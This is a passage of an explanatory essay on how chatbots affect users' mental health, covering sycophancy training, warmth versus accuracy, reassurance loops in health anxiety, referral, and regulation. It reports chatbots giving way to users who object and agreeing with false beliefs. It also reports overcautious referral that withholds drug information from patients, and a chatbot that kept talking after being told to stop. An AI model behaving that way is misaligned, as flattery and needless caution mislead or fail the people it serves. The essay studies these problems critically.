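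Longer messages may show deeper thought or defensiveness. Hall and Hart measured people only around a single conversation, so we don't know whether anyone handled the problem differently afterwards. Challenging someone is also harsher than asking what they might have missed.

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) report a randomized trial with 254 British and American adults who had been through a breakup. Their chatbot, overit, uses a single session to help people reinterpret what happened. They report a lasting fall in distress. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot that someone opens every night, because overit has one task and a clear end.

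People may not need a chatbot to reflect on a problem. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a trial with 258 people who were in a relationship conflict that didn't involve abuse. Half had one session with Amanda, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, and half did a writing exercise about the conflict. Participants found both helpful, with no clear difference. People doing the writing exercise had no one to agree with them, so the benefit may have come from having to set out the problem. But the trial had no group that did neither, so some of the benefit may have come from the passing of time.

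Questions can also harm some users. Asking someone with OCD "What makes you think the door was locked?" could start another round of checking.

### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also change the model itself. Anthropic found that users argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas of advice, and that Claude tended to give way when they did. The company therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticized Claude's first assessment or answered it with a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. This grader had no stake in the dispute, whereas the rater in ordinary preference training may be the person who wants comfort.

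Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 maintained that the texts weren't clingy and pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout.

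This test is demanding because the chatbot has to change course partway through a conversation, but like OpenAI's tests, it puts the older models at a disadvantage. Anthropic changed other things between versions and says it can't tell how much the new training contributed. It also hasn't tracked what the users did with the advice.

### Whether warmth can survive without agreement

Sympathy is worth keeping when a developer removes agreement from a chatbot's replies. In an experiment with more than 1,200 people, described in UCLA Anderson Review, people were less angry after talking to a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings than after talking to one that didn't.

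In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly without changing its content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

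On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user kindly enough, while the warm one offers sympathy and says the user is right.

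Three models that the team trained on cold, blunt versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals, or better, so training alone didn't cause the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only the usual tests could miss the problem. Asking for warmth in a model's hidden instructions, without training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

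However, the team counted validating language as part of warmth, along with expressions of empathy, informal wording and words like "we". A model trained to write "you're right to feel that way" thousands of times may learn to tell users they're right as well as to sympathise with them. The experiment shows that one common way of making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic, but not that every way does.

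Ibrahim and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. In OpenAI's published reply to the user who feared aircraft were stealing their thoughts, the model acknowledged the fear but rejected the belief. This shows that a model can be both warm and accurate at least some of the time.

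Users may still prefer a rival that agrees with them, as people did in the experiments by Cheng's team and by Hall and Hart. Suppose a chatbot agrees when it shouldn't in 20% of personal conversations, and its developer cuts that to 10%, but some users leave for a rival where the figure is 40%. The average rate across all these users would rise above the original 20% only if more than a third of them left. But the people who leave may be the ones who most wanted agreement, and they would be worse off even if the average fell.

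### Break reminders and session limits

None of this changes how often people ask. The mildest attempt to change that is the break reminder, which OpenAI and others have added to suggest pausing during long sessions. There is little public evidence on whether these reminders shorten conversations, let alone whether they make people feel better.

Reminders triggered by long sessions will also miss many of the people at risk. In the survey of companion users, more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour, so a reminder after three hours would reach very few. It might well reach a woman who has finally begun to describe an assault, and she could take it to mean that she has said too much.

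A firm limit on use would be harder to ignore. The closest test is the experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely, but they mostly used ChatGPT for work and had agreed to stop. The result may not apply to someone who is cut off at one in the morning, when nobody else is awake. That person could also open another company's chatbot.

Reminders and limits are based on minutes of use, which are a poor measure of problematic use. For a man who fears he has a brain tumour, a pause should depend on whether he is repeating the same question.

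### One health fear, three requests

In an invented example, a man writes at 11:10 p.m. that his eyelid has been twitching since lunch and asks if it could be a brain tumour. The chatbot replies that a twitching eyelid on its own is almost always harmless and usually comes from tiredness, caffeine or strain. It adds that he should see a doctor if the twitch lasts more than two weeks or spreads, and get urgent help if his face droops or goes weak.

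Fifteen minutes later he asks whether it matters that it's only one eye. The chatbot says that twitches usually affect one eye, and asks if anything has changed. Nothing has. At 11:40 he writes, "But are you sure?"

This time the chatbot writes, "You've asked about this three times in half an hour, and the twitch hasn't changed. I think another answer would reassure you for no longer than the last one did." It suggests that he write down how likely he thinks a tumour is, leave his phone in the kitchen and look at his estimate again after breakfast. It also says that the advice about urgent symptoms still applies.

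The first answer matters most, since it gives him the facts and a threshold for acting. The chatbot then keeps to that threshold, unlike the one in Pan and colleagues' study, which gave the man new criteria as soon as he asked again. The second reply checks for new information, because a repeated question sometimes means that the first answer was unclear or that the person has got worse. Writing down a number gives him a prediction to compare with how he is in the morning, a comparison that exposure therapy is meant to set up. The pause restores some of what Zaboski and colleagues call therapeutic friction.

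It could go wrong in several ways. Any list of warning signs gives him things to check, so he may spend the night looking in the mirror for a drooping face. He can restart the count by opening a new chat unless the product saves the old one, which means the company has to keep a record of his fears. The threshold of three requests is also arbitrary. A person with memory problems might ask three times for reasons unrelated to anxiety.

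Nobody has tested this exchange on patients. Researchers could give people with health anxiety either this chatbot or one that answers every time, and record how soon the urge to ask returns and how anxious people are after a month. They would also need to count delayed visits to a doctor, because the chatbot will eventually stop answering someone who is really ill.

### When caution feeds the fear

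A careful developer might have had the chatbot also suggest that the man see a doctor, just to be safe. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such advice harms people with OCD and health anxiety. The advice suits someone with a worrying symptom, but someone preoccupied with a tiny risk may take it as proof that the risk is real. They expect it to lead some people to get needless tests and clean excessively, and others to avoid clinics for fear of infection. They cite a study in which people with severe health anxiety felt worse after looking up symptoms online, while people with little anxiety felt relieved.

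The team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen 21 questions in August 2025, based on the past, present or imagined worries of two members who have or have had OCD. In one question, doctors had already examined the user's chest pain more than 20 times and found it harmless. The questions didn't mention OCD, because many users with OCD don't disclose it or don't know they have it. They think a chatbot should infer the anxiety from how a person writes.

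The test is too small to show how common the problem is, and it measured only replies, so it can't show that caution made anyone worse. It does show that over-caution is hard to judge. When a second person labelled ten of the replies, the two raters agreed only half the time on whether a reply encouraged "what if" thinking. A developer couldn't reliably train a model on labels this inconsistent.

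### Referral and warnings about a chatbot's limits

Referral raises the same difficulty. Anthropic trains Claude to point people who mention suicide or self-harm towards a helpline, a professional, or a friend or relative they trust. Few people would object to that, but chatbots nearly always refer people in much less urgent situations too.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models descriptions of 19 cases, from panic disorder to ordinary stress. They wrote three versions of each case, in the words of a clinician, a worried relative and the patient. An automated judge found advice to consult a professional in 95% of replies to patients and relatives, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. These figures are probably too high, since in a sample of replies the judge found such advice in 85% and human coders found it in 74%.

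Most of these cases were serious enough for the advice to be sound, but patients also got less information. The team's example is lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question was simply what the model would recommend, 92% of replies to clinicians recommended the drug, compared with 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked about medication, they heard of the drug 79% of the time. Patients who don't know what to ask therefore learn less, and may have less to discuss at an appointment.

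A chatbot that cautiously refers people to a professional can leave them without help. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If a woman has been on a waiting list for four months, telling her to speak to a therapist gives her nothing she can do tonight. The chatbot could still ask whether she is safe, help her with the next few hours and suggest something she can reach, such as a free helpline or a letter asking the clinic for an earlier date.

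A developer can also state a chatbot's limits before the conversation starts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 768 college students in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot that answered questions about stress, sleep and where to find help. Some descriptions included a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that students should contact a professional if their distress became severe. Some included a promise to protect students' data, and others included both or neither. The team randomly assigned 192 students to each of the four versions and had them answer questions on scales from 1 to 5.

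| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy promise | Boundary warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of over-relying on the chatbot | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

Averaged over both privacy conditions, the warning lowered the first rating and raised the second by about half a point each (Cohen's d about 0.7 for both). These are large effects for a few sentences. The warning also made students slightly more willing to use the chatbot.

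The effects are probably larger than they would be in real use. The warning told students to contact a professional if distress was severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would do so. A student could score well just by having read carefully. Nobody used a chatbot or needed help at the time, and the team didn't check who later sought help. A frightened person who sees the same warning every night may also stop noticing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the warning again when a user mentions severe distress, and recording whether people follow the links to real services.

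### Helping people reach someone they know

In the UBC trial, texting another student reduced loneliness and a supportive chatbot didn't, which is a reason to design chatbots that encourage users to contact other people, not only professionals. One way is to help users prepare for a difficult conversation. In the experiment that the Association for Psychological Science described, such preparation made people more likely to have the conversation.

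In a few minutes, a chatbot can help someone prepare to talk to another person. If a man writes that he can't tell his brother how bad things have got, it can ask what he most wants his brother to know and help him cut the answer down to two sentences he could send. It can also help him prepare for a doctor's appointment by listing his symptoms in date order. Under Pan and colleagues' aim of Continuity, it would later ask whether he sent the message. If he keeps rewriting the message and never sends it, the preparation has become another way of avoiding his brother.

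A chatbot should ask who is available before it recommends "family", because some people have no relative to contact and others live with the person they are afraid of. People may also have support they don't mention. Of the people who asked Claude for guidance, 22% mentioned having tried other sources of support, but the rest may have had some too.

An emergency contact is someone the user names in advance, whom the company alerts if the conversation shows signs of serious danger. Letting the user choose this person is better than having the company guess, but false alarms are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. At that rate, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would send about three false alerts for every four correct ones.

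Trained staff could weed out many of the false alerts, but their review would delay real ones in an emergency. A mother may forgive a false alarm at midnight, but her son may remove her as a contact or stop telling the chatbot anything serious. It is unknown whether these alerts save more people than they discourage from disclosing serious problems.

### Testing long conversations before release

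A developer can look for many of these failures before release by having one language model play a patient and another score the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with nine chatbots and found that they behaved better with simulated users who had no mental health problem. Testing only with healthy users would therefore have understated the failures.

To check the automated scores, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The automated judge is thus about as reliable as one clinician, but neither is very reliable. It should be better at comparing nine chatbots over hundreds of conversations than at scoring a single reply.

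The study's design probably explains part of the rise in worrying replies over a conversation. The team ended a conversation once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so the last reply was often the worst. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the team replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let both versions continue. The chatbot's next reply was roughly 0.4 standard deviations less worrying in the corrected version, and some of the difference lasted for at least five turns. Catching one bad reply before the user sees it could therefore improve the ones that follow.

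Longer conversations are riskier even if a chatbot never drifts. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. A conversation with 10 replies then has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one, and one with 300 replies has a 95% chance. This test stopped after 10 turns, so it can't show what happens to people like the 19 whose conversations ran into the hundreds or thousands of messages.

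Tests of how chatbots respond to people with OCD also have to cover more than one conversation. The simulated user should come back every morning for a month with the same fear in different words. The test should use the product as the public gets it, with memory switched on. Weilnhammer's team tested the models without each company's added instructions and safeguards. The judge should count how often the chatbot gives the same reassurance. On a few mornings the user should report a new and dangerous symptom, such as chest pain spreading to the arm, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing to answer.

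### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly chosen reminders and referral to crisis services.

| Rule | In force since | Reminders | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human | A protocol to detect signs and refer users to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | For users the company knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
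| China's rules on human-like AI, as drafted in December 2025 | 2026 | After two hours of continuous use, to pause | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |

The two American laws cover companion chatbots, which they define by capabilities such as keeping up a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose chatbot with a memory may fit that definition, but its maker could dispute it. New York's reminder tells people that they aren't talking to a human and doesn't mention taking a break. Most people already know they're talking to a chatbot, and knowing it didn't stop participants in Vecchione and colleagues' diary study from talking for hours.

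The Chinese draft went further by barring companies from designing their products to create dependence or replace social contact. It also required companion services to let users leave when they ask to. That rule would have been useful to one of Vecchione's participants, whose chatbot kept talking after being told to stop.

Neither American law requires a company to test for sycophancy, limit repeated reassurance or help people contact a friend. That is partly because a regulator can easily check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but not whether a chatbot should have agreed with someone about their sister. Regulators could still require companies to run long simulated conversations and publish the results, which would at least let outsiders compare products.
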